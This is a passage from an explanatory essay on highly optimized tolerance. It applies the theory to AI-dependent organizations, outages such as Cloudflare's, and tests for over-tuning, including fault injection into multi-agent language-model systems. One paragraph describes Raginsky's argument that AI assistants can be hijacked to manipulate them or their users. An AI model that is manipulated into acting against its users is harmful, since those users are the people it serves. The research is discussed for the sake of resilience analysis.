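Most customers seem to have coped by using a weaker model. The State of AI, a news site, reports that tasks already running on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 failed with errors, while new requests went to a less capable model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. The marketing agency TripleDart judged in *Are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gone?* that the direct harm was small for most teams, because the models were only days old and few products relied on them yet.

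Computer security teams objected more strongly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than 100 technology and security executives told the government in a letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations earlier that month. The letter is evidence that these customers valued the models, but it was also meant to get the order lifted and does not measure what they lost.

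The withdrawal was therefore a mild test. A company that had used Fable 5 for a year might have redesigned its work around tasks that Opus 4.8 could not do and laid off the people who used to do them. Falling back to Opus 4.8 also worked only because the order named just two models. A court order, security breach or bankruptcy that affected all of Anthropic would have taken away Opus 4.8 as well.

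A second supplier protects against trouble at the first, but it may depend on the same government. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An early Lawfare analysis had said the government reportedly had no plans for similar export controls on comparable models. By October, another Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the government's role as a licensing system in practice. A technology industry source told Axios, for *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI.

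A spare AI model is much cheaper to keep than a spare nurse or transformer. Most suppliers charge for use, so a company pays almost nothing for a second model until it needs it. The company does have to test in advance that its programs work with the second model, and repeat the tests when either model changes. If a supplier fails, all its customers may also turn to the same pay-per-use backup at once. A model downloaded to the company's own computers gives more protection because no supplier can switch it off remotely, but the company must have enough computers to run it.

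### Does the time that AI saves become slack?

AI adds slack most directly when it lets people finish their work sooner. A scientist who saved seven hours in a 40-hour week, for example, would free more than a sixth of her time.

The saved time may also turn into more work. If AI helps scientists think of hypotheses faster than they can test them, untested hypotheses will pile up. A laboratory can then have less slack in testing, its slowest stage, even though each scientist saves time.

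Evidence on what people do with the time AI saves them is limited. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Humlum and Vestergaard, combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records. Chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their time on average, but their recorded hours and pay hardly changed. The saved time must have gone into other tasks or breaks, and the records cannot show which. The chatbots in the study were also much less capable than those of late 2026.

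The workplace software company ActivTrak reports that people who use AI work 90 minutes a day longer than people who do not (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). This suggests that many AI users have little time to spare, but it does not show that AI lengthens the working day, because people with more work may be more likely to use AI.

Time that people fill with other work can still serve as a reserve if that work can wait. A hospital pharmacist who spends two saved hours a day improving the stock records can put that work off when a colleague is ill. If she spends the hours serving another ward, that ward needs her every day, so the hospital gets more done but has no more spare capacity than before.

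AI can also stand in for absent people if it is not already doing their work. If illness keeps half of the call center's ten agents at home, the other five can take only 50 of the 80 calls an hour. A chatbot that the company normally leaves switched off could take the remaining 30, if it can answer those callers' questions. But the company would have to pay all ten agents in ordinary weeks, even though its chatbot could do half of their work.

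## What does the theory predict for institutions and infrastructure run with AI?

Highly optimized tolerance makes predictions about AI only where an organization uses it to place limited protection so as to minimize average loss, as the forester in Carlson and Doyle's model does with firebreaks. A hospital that uses AI forecasts of admissions to schedule nurses meets this condition, but a company that uses AI to write advertisements does not. For organizations that meet it, the theory's models imply four predictions. Each depends on different assumptions, so evidence against one need not count against the others.

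### Four predictions

Routine failures should become milder, because common hazards contribute most to the average loss that the designer minimizes. In the three-hazard example, dividing the budget optimally instead of equally lowers the loss from the most common hazard from 2 to 0.42. An organization that records only losses above 1 would record a failure in one period out of ten instead of in every period. The prediction is wrong if organizations that tune their protection with AI have as many routine failures as similar ones that don't. It is the least distinctive of the four predictions, since almost any useful technology should reduce routine failures.

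As organizations tune their protection more closely, a few events should account for a larger share of the total loss. In the example, the rarest tenth of events causes a tenth of the loss when the budget is split equally among hazards, but 54 percent when it is split optimally. The prediction applies only if hazards differ widely in probability and protection has diminishing returns. It would be undermined if the share stayed level or fell with closer tuning. But a rising share is not necessarily a bad sign. If the budget in the example grows from 1 to 1.2, the share rises to 68 percent even though the loss from each hazard falls.

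The largest losses should come from disturbances that the organization rated as unlikely, because an optimal design protects least against those. The prediction fails if most of the largest losses come from hazards rated as likely. Testing this requires the probabilities the organization used before the failure, because afterwards people can describe almost any cause as one they had underrated. AI may make the test easier, because a forecasting program produces numerical probabilities that the organization can save with a date.

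Flaws in the protection itself should do unusually large damage. The forest model implies this because one tree growing in a firebreak joins two stands. The probability-loss-resource model does not, because it has no barriers that could fail. Evidence that faults in protective systems do no more damage on average than faults in comparable parts of the same organization would count against the prediction.

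### Cloudflare's outage

A Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025 illustrates the prediction about flaws. Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its filters is a machine learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from an automated program, or bot. The model uses a file that lists which traits of a request, called features, it should consider. Cloudflare (2025) reported on the day of the outage that its systems generate this file every five minutes and send it to the whole network, because attackers change their tactics quickly.

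That morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database as part of work to make it more secure and reliable. The query that builds the file then began returning duplicate entries. The traffic-handling software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the newer version crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away people.

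The engineers at first suspected an attack. The change had reached only part of the database, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also went down. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and all systems were working normally after nearly six. Cloudflare called it its worst outage since 2019.

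The limit of 200 features was itself a safeguard against using too much memory. As with CrowdStrike's update, sending each file everywhere within minutes exposed all customers to the same mistake. In other ways the case fits the theory less well. The limit was more than three times normal use, so the system had spare capacity, but it had no safe response to a bad file, such as continuing to use the previous one. Cloudflare has since said it will check its own files as strictly as it checks customers' input and add more switches for turning off features across the network. Neither measure should reduce performance much, so Cloudflare could probably have avoided this fragility without a large tradeoff. The fault also did not lie in anything the machine learning model had learned.

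One case is weak evidence, especially when it became known because it was a failure. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet performance, notes that Cloudflare had another outage on December 5, but two outages at one company do not establish a rate. A proper test would collect all the outages at many such companies and compare faults in filters with faults in other software that handles every request. The comparison is needed because the damage might come from the filter's position in the network rather than its protective role.

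### Many optimizers instead of one

The forest model has one planner, whereas an economy has many firms that each protect mainly themselves. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and three colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories divided a forest of 128 by 128 sites into equal square plots with separate owners. The number of owners ranged from 1 to 16,384, or one per site. Each owner tried to maximize the expected number of surviving trees on the plot, minus the cost of planting. The owners repeatedly responded to one another's layouts to approximate a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no owner can gain by changing only their own plot.

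A strip of 10,000 sites shows why owners' interests conflict. Suppose one spark is equally likely to land on any site, and planting a tree costs 90 percent of what a surviving tree is worth. The spark burns the whole stand it lands in, so each tree in a stand of *k* trees has a *k* in 10,000 chance of burning. A single owner of the whole strip does best with stands of about 31 trees. If every site has a different owner, each is willing to plant as long as his own tree has less than a 10 percent chance of burning. Stands of equal size then end up with between about 500 and 1,000 trees. Each owner considers the risk to his own tree, but not that it lets fire spread between his neighbors' trees. Even with stands of 500, the owners' combined profit is only a little more than half of what the single owner would earn.

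On the square forest, the combined yield stayed fairly close to the single owner's with fewer than 256 owners. With more owners it dropped sharply, and with 4,096 owners and free planting it was almost zero. Higher planting costs made the drop less severe.

The layout changed much sooner. A single owner put most of the firebreaks in the corner where sparks were common. With four owners, that corner belonged to one of them, and the others built firebreaks to keep out fires from neighboring plots. With 16, the firebreaks were spread almost evenly and had little to do with where sparks landed. Neighbors often built firebreaks that protected several plots, because each of them benefited. With 4,096 owners, each plot had only four sites, so giving one up for a firebreak was worthwhile only near the most dangerous corner.

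Vorobeychik and colleagues then moved the center of the sparks to random places. Forests with 16 to 1,024 owners coped better than the single owner's forest because their firebreaks were not concentrated in one corner. But large fires became more common as the number of owners grew. Fire sizes roughly followed a power law when there were few owners, but the distribution curved away from one when there were many. In this model, dividing the forest made the tail of losses heavier but reduced sensitivity to a wrong disturbance model, which supports treating claims about heavy tails and claims about this sensitivity separately.

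By analogy, many firms that each tune their own protection with AI might cope better with changed conditions than a single planner would, but they might also suffer larger failures that spread from one firm to another. The analogy holds only if firms decide separately. Every owner in the simulation also knows the true distribution of sparks, but firms that buy forecasts from the same AI supplier may share its errors.

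Suppose each of 100 firms has a 10 percent chance of badly underestimating a hazard. If their errors are independent, about 10 firms are wrong at any time, and the chance that more than 30 are wrong at once is less than one in a million. If they all rely on the same forecast, there is a 10 percent chance that all 100 are wrong at once. The firms would then share one disturbance model, as a single planner does, but still ignore the damage they cause to one another. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, warns that optimization with AI could erode resilience that depends on diversity and redundancy. This judgment about what could happen does not show how similar firms' decisions have become.

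Vorobeychik and colleagues tested a simple way to make owners pay for the risk they create by fining them for each tree planted. When every site in the simulation had a different owner, a small fine helped a lot and larger fines added little. With few owners, fines had no benefit or reduced the combined yield. A fine on every tree also discourages harmless planting, so charging for the specific connections that let damage spread might work better.

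### Hijacking, antifragility and disempowerment

Maxim Raginsky, who writes the engineering and machine learning newsletter *The Art of the Realizable*, applied the theory to AI in his essay *The Paradox of Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2025). He describes technology as layers that hide their complexity from one another. The developer of an email program, for example, can ignore how the internet moves its data. Hiding complexity makes a system easy to use, but it also lets someone exploit one layer without being detected in the others, as computer viruses and financial scams do. In Raginsky's view, an AI assistant creates the illusion of a person with intentions, and developers use human feedback to force it into a HOT state. People can then use the same interface that makes the illusion useful to manipulate the assistant or its users.

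The essay uses the theory as an analogy. Raginsky does not specify a scarce resource or a distribution of losses, and he reports no measurements. Unlike sparks, hijackers can look for the weakest point, while the theory's derivations assume fixed probabilities. Researchers could test his claim by comparing versions of one assistant with different amounts of training on human feedback. The results would support it if more of this training made the assistant better at resisting familiar kinds of manipulation but worse at resisting unfamiliar ones.

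Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that passing a fixed set of safety tests gives false confidence, because the world keeps changing and developers' picture of it is incomplete. They want AI systems to be *antifragile*, Nassim Taleb's term for things that benefit from shocks. They measure this by the gap between how well the best possible strategy would do in the real world and how well the strategy that looks best to developers actually does. A system is fragile if the average gap grows over time, and antifragile if it shrinks.

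Jin and Lee derive a minimum size for this gap. Suppose developers overestimate the value of their chosen strategy by at least 10 points, misjudge the value of the best strategy by at most 2, and think the chosen one is better by at most 3. The real gap must then be at least 10 − 2 − 3, or 5 points. They also conclude that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex AI systems, but the theorem they cite proves only that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, some mistaken picture of the world would make a disastrous strategy look best. It does not show whether, or how often, developers hold such a picture.

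Their remedy is to keep stress-testing a system in simulations or on a small scale, and to update the disturbance model after each surprise. This would relax the theory's assumption that the model stays fixed once the design is finished. Jin and Lee acknowledge that no method can eliminate the gap when conditions change abruptly or attackers adapt quickly. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) points out a physical limit: a large enough shock exhausts any finite buffer, so a claim of antifragility has to name the kind and range of shocks it covers. Evidence from working systems is still thin. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) looks for signs that groups of language models could learn from stress, but does not claim that they already improve under it.

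*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that need not involve any sudden failure. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because firms need them as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does people's work better or more cheaply, competition will push institutions to use fewer people, even if every AI system does exactly what its operator wants. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. Redistributing the profits from AI would keep people fed, but might leave them dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

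The connection to highly optimized tolerance is again an analogy. A police officer who can refuse an unlawful order is somewhat like a firebreak, because institutions pay for her every year but rarely need that ability. Minimizing ordinary costs gives them no reason to keep her for it. But most workers are not idle reserves. Institutions would replace them because AI did their jobs better, and any protection they provided would disappear as a side effect. The predicted harm is also a lasting loss of influence, which need not have a heavy-tailed distribution. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a scenario closer to the theory, in which many small disruptions weaken society's resilience until one critical event causes a catastrophe.

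Kulveit and colleagues have historical evidence that governments respond to their dependence on citizens, but their account of how AI will change that dependence is a forecast. They propose tracking, among other measures, labor's share of national income, which has stayed near 60 percent in the United States for more than a century. If that share fell a long way and governments stayed just as responsive to voters, that would count against their argument. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), scenarios of this kind assume that AI progress continues without interruption. A large failure could break the trend if it led institutions to bring people back, as Commonwealth Bank of Australia did on a small scale.

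### What could defeat the predictions?

AI may reduce the number of hazards that a disturbance model leaves out, because it can read far more accident reports than a safety team and simulate combinations of events that have never occurred. Suppose it finds a fourth hazard with a probability of 1 percent, and the other three keep their relative probabilities. Including the fourth hazard when optimizing the budget reduces its loss in the model from unlimited to 13.4. The extreme losses that the theory predicts from unlisted hazards would therefore not occur if AI found those hazards in time and the organization paid for protection.

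However, listing more hazards does not remove the heavy tail. The loss from the previously rarest hazard rises from 12.5 to 13.5 because the same budget now has to cover four hazards, and the two rarest hazards still cause the largest losses. AI trained mostly on records of past events may also miss the hazards that people miss. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on AI in critical infrastructure, proposes automating low-risk or urgent tasks but leaving people in command when something unexpected happens. People who take over only on such occasions get little practice, so it also calls for substantial investment in training with simulations.

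Faster redesign can limit the losses the theory predicts when a design assumes the wrong hazard probabilities. Suppose the most common and the rarest of the three hazards swap probabilities once every 100 periods. If the designer needs 20 periods to notice and move her resources, her average loss is 2.97, compared with 2.00 if she divided them equally among the hazards. If AI shortens the delay to 2 periods, her average loss is 1.03. The optimized design beats equal division whenever the delay is shorter than about 11 periods. This assumes that moving protection is free and that the organization survives the losses it suffers before it adapts. The new design also has to be sound, because rapid updates can spread errors, as they spread the bad file at Cloudflare.

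Learning quickly from recent events can also create fragility. Zhou and colleagues found similar results in the competition between hares and tortoises when they replaced the tortoises with grids that mutated slowly but, like the hares, judged fitness by a single spark. Because they changed slowly, these grids lost protection more slowly during quiet periods. The simulated immune system in *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* replaces some of its general-purpose cells with specialized ones after every infection. In one example, the loss from an infection fell from 8,860 the first time to 1,525 the second. But over a run of 400 infections, the expected loss fell until about the 250th and then rose, while the spread of possible losses grew throughout. Fast redesign is therefore safest when an organization keeps a general reserve that the redesign cannot change.

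The prediction that a few events will dominate the total loss is the easiest to prevent from coming true, because an organization can instruct its AI system to avoid large losses. If the designer in the three-hazard example limits every loss to 4, the share of the total loss from the rarest tenth of events falls from 54 to 40 percent, while the expected loss rises moderately. But this calculation assumes that every hazard is listed and that the protection works. An instruction to avoid large losses does not help a program foresee an unlisted hazard, such as a database query that starts returning duplicates.

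Whoever gives the instruction must also want to prevent the large losses, and limited liability and short-term competition can both weaken that motive. A regulator could require every firm to limit its largest loss, but the limit would have to cover damage that spreads to other firms, which no firm can see in its own records.

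## How can over-tuning be detected before a large failure?

A system is over-tuned if its designers gained a little performance under expected disturbances by accepting much larger losses when the disturbance model is slightly wrong or a part has a flaw. Over-tuning rarely shows in the operating record, because the system performs well until an unusual disturbance or flaw appears. Testers can detect it sooner by deliberately changing the disturbances or the design in a calculation, a simulation or a small part of the real system.

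### What a good record shows

If a system's runs are independent and each has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use this "rule of three". If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a side effect, its true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. Similarly, a designer needs about 300 periods without a hazard to support the claim that its probability is at most 1 percent per period.

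The rule assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. If 1,000 tests come in 10 batches of 100, and all the tests in a batch succeed or fail together, they amount to 10 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 26 percent instead of 0.3 percent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation can make claims about reliability dangerously optimistic.

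More successful tests can make a very cautious assessor less confident in a system's reliability, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). If each test nearly always repeats the result of the one before, a system whose failure rate is slightly too high could still produce a long run of successes.

A record that includes some losses is also a poor guide to the worst case. If losses follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1 and a smallest loss of 1, the chance that a single loss is at most *x* is 1 − 1/*x*. The chance that all *n* losses are at most *x* is (1 − 1/*x*)^*n*, the step from which *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the distribution of the largest value. Setting this chance to one half gives the median largest loss:

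median largest loss = 1 / (1 − 2^(−1/*n*))

Suppose the chance that an event exceeds x times the minimum size is 1/x. The median size of the largest event is then about 29 times the minimum for 20 events and about 1,440 times for 1,000. Whatever the distribution, the next 1,000 events have an even chance of including one larger than any of the previous 1,000. With this power law, the chance of one more than twice as large as the previous record is about one in three, and the chance of one more than ten times as large is about one in eleven. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) compares someone who plans for the worst loss on record to a fool who believes that the tallest mountain he has seen is the tallest there is.

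### Changing the disturbances in a calculation

The easiest test is to recalculate the expected loss with different probabilities while keeping the loss from each hazard fixed. In the three-hazard example, moving one percentage point of probability from the most common hazard to the rarest raises the expected loss by 15 percent. If the designer had limited the largest loss to 4, the same shift would raise the expected loss by only 3 percent.

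A steep rise in a system's expected loss after a small, plausible change in the assumed hazard probabilities is a sign of over-tuning. Calculating expected loss requires a credible estimate of every loss, including losses from hazards that have never occurred. The calculation also omits any hazard missing from the designer's list.

### Damaging the design on purpose

Testers can remove or corrupt one protective element, such as a firebreak or a backup computer, and measure how much losses rise. They can also slightly change a design parameter, such as a controller's gain. Both tests apply Carlson and Doyle's suggestion that a system is probably HOT if small rearrangements change its behavior radically. Carlson and Doyle add that it is hard to predict which details of a HOT system matter, because it is robust to some and sensitive to others. Testers therefore have to check many details. In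 a system with 1,000 elements, removing each element in turn takes 1,000 tests, but removing every possible pair takes almost 500,000.

A very large loss from a tiny flaw suggests over-tuning if a slightly less efficient design would have contained the loss. Heavy damage from removing one part is weaker evidence, since even a crude system has parts it cannot work without.

Testing a design with small parameter changes can miss a serious weakness. Moving 1 percent of the budget in the optimized three-hazard design hardly changes the expected loss, yet the design does very badly if the most common and the rarest hazard swap probabilities. The same kind of test does reveal the weakness in Doyle's LQG controller, because a push a few percent too strong makes the loop unstable. The result can also depend on how testers measure a "small" change, as the dispute over the magnetic suspension's controller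 showed.

### Comparing designs and backing off

Testers can compare the optimized design with a cruder one. If the cruder design suffers just as much from the same shocks, optimization is probably not the cause of the weakness. The result can depend on the size of the shock. The optimized three-hazard design does worse than equal shares after a complete swap but better after a small change. Testers should therefore report how large a shock has to be before the cruder design does better, so that others can judge whether such a shock is plausible.

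Designers can also calculate how much nominal performance they would lose by moving slightly away from the optimum. In the three-hazard example, each unit taken off the largest loss adds only about 0.01 to the expected loss at first, but 0.50 in the last step to equal shares. A designer who has not taken even the first step could reduce the largest loss with very little increase in expected loss. If the first step already sacrifices a lot of performance, as it did for the unstable X-29, the fragility may be worth accepting. Like the first test, this calculation leaves out unlisted hazards.

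### Fault injection in software

Software companies can run some of these tests on systems that customers are using. Netflix's program Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen machines that run its video service. According to *Chaos Engineering* (2017), written by a team at Netflix, the company's engineers now routinely design their services to survive the loss of a machine.

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a more controlled version. One Netflix service records where each viewer stopped watching. If it fails, viewers should lose their place but still be able to watch videos. To check this, the test program makes the service fail for a random 1 percent of users and compares how many of them start a video successfully with the number in another random 1 percent. Basiri and colleagues explain that such backup behavior rarely runs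 in normal operation, so engineers have less reason to trust it.

The experiments run only during working hours, affect at most 5 percent of the traffic in a region, and stop automatically if customers suffer too much. These limits make the tests safe, but they also mean the tests miss failures that appear only at full scale. For example, a backup that can handle 1 percent of users might fail if everyone needed it at once.

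Developers also test some kinds of fault much more than others. *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,275 GitHub repositories that use fault-injection tools. About 75 percent of the 2,410 faults it found were network faults or machine shutdowns, and only 2.6 percent were faults in the application itself. Public repositories may not represent what large companies test privately. Still, CrowdStrike's and Cloudflare's outages both began with a file that their software could not handle, which is closer to an application fault. In 2017, *Chaos Engineering* had already listed a malformed configuration value among the conditions worth testing.

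### Stress tests of power grids

Grid planners cannot black out a region as a test, so they simulate failures. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, directed NERC to write a standard for extreme heat and cold. The standard, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*, requires a new assessment at least every five years. Planners choose one hot and one cold event, each among the 20 most extreme in at least 40 years of temperature records. They then simulate the loss of a single generator, line or transformer, and of two lines that share towers. They also run "sensitivity cases", in which they change the demand, the available generation or the power flowing between regions.

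The standard combines removal tests with changed conditions, but it treats the results differently. If the grid fails the main case with all its equipment working, or after a single loss, planners must prepare a plan to correct the problem. If it becomes unstable only in a sensitivity case, they only have to evaluate and document possible actions. A grid that narrowly passes the main case but collapses when demand is slightly higher shows a typical sign of over-tuning, yet the standard does not require anyone to fix it.

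The list of simulated losses also omits large customers. On July 10, 2024, the eastern grid suddenly lost 1,500 megawatts of data center load after a fault on one line. The fault caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds as the line's reconnection system repeatedly tried to restore it. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, some data centers count such dips, typically switch to backup power after three within a minute, and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 megawatts left the grid at the third dip. The line's reconnection system and the data centers' protection each worked as intended, so testing them separately would probably have found nothing wrong. NERC notes that planners had prepared for large losses of generation but not for the simultaneous loss of so much demand.

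A small failure like this is a useful test if people act on it. But on July 22, 2026, another line fault in Virginia led data centers to drop off PJM's grid. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, puts the lost demand at 3.8 gigawatts and reports that PJM called it the largest such event in its history. The grid withstood it. *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, written for Power Magazine by an engineer who designs data center power systems, reports that NERC had issued an alert about such customers in May and that, less than a week before the event, FERC had ordered NERC to file new standards by the end of the year.

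Grid operators also rehearse their response to emergencies. The American Public Power Association (2025) reports that more than 370 organizations took part in a two-day exercise based on cyber and physical attacks in November 2025. Such exercises test whether people can carry out their plans, but do not show how the equipment would behave.

### Stress tests of AI agents

Researchers have begun applying fault injection to groups of AI agents, language models that divide up a task and message one another. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran such systems more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, including programming and office work. They dropped, delayed or altered messages between agents. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7 percent were silent, which means the system carried on without an immediate sign of trouble and later failed. When the fault removed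 part of a message but left it readable, 76.2 percent of failures were silent. An operator who counts only error messages would miss many failures.

Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of organizing the agents under the same faults. In two of them, evidence had only one path to the agent that makes the final decision, and only about 3 percent of the runs with faults succeeded. The third added a direct second path for the same evidence, and 53 percent of its runs with faults succeeded. In a matched comparison, switching to the third arrangement rescued 19 to 27 percent of failed runs, while switching to a different language model rescued at most 4.5 percent. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which injects faults into the connections between agents and outside tools, likewise finds that larger models are not more tolerant of faults.

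*When Stress Becomes Signal* compares how five systems of varying complexity assess the risks of banks. The systems worked from 50 clean descriptions and 500 versions with contradictions, ambiguities, outdated figures or too much detail, and an automatic judge scored their answers from 0 to 1. An ensemble, in which three agents work separately and a fourth combines their answers, scored highest on the clean descriptions (0.840) but lowest on the altered ones (0.543). A single agent scored 0.831 on the clean descriptions and 0.566 on the altered ones.

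This reversal resembles over-tuning, but the differences are small and come from one subject and one judge. The study also did not vary how closely the systems were tuned. It measures each system's potential to learn from stress by using the judge's scores to estimate how widely the effective stress on that system varied. A wide spread does not indicate present robustness, since the ensemble had both the widest spread and the largest fall in quality.

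### The choice of shocks

All of these tests depend on what the testers decide to try. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, five of the six kinds of fault hit the step where one agent hands evidence to the next, which is where the second path helps. When messages went missing at earlier steps, the three arrangements differed by less than one percentage point. If most of the faults had hit those earlier steps, the experiment would have found hardly any benefit from the second path.

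Records of real incidents make the choice of test faults less arbitrary. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* bases its mix of faults on incidents from 1,774 software repositories. But such a mix still models only past disturbances. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the Iberian blackout was the first in continental Europe in which rising voltage and disconnecting power plants formed part of the cascade, so no list of earlier blackouts there would have included this combination.

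Designers can also tune a system to a known test, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Suppose a regulator tests only the middle one of the three hazards and requires its loss to be at most 2. The designer's best way to meet this requirement is to move resources to that hazard from the other two. The loss from the rarest hazard rises from 12.49 to 14.73, so the system passes the test but its worst case is worse than before. If the regulator instead picked the hazard at random after the design was finished, the designer would have to limit the losses from all three. Random selection would still not test a fourth hazard that neither had thought of.
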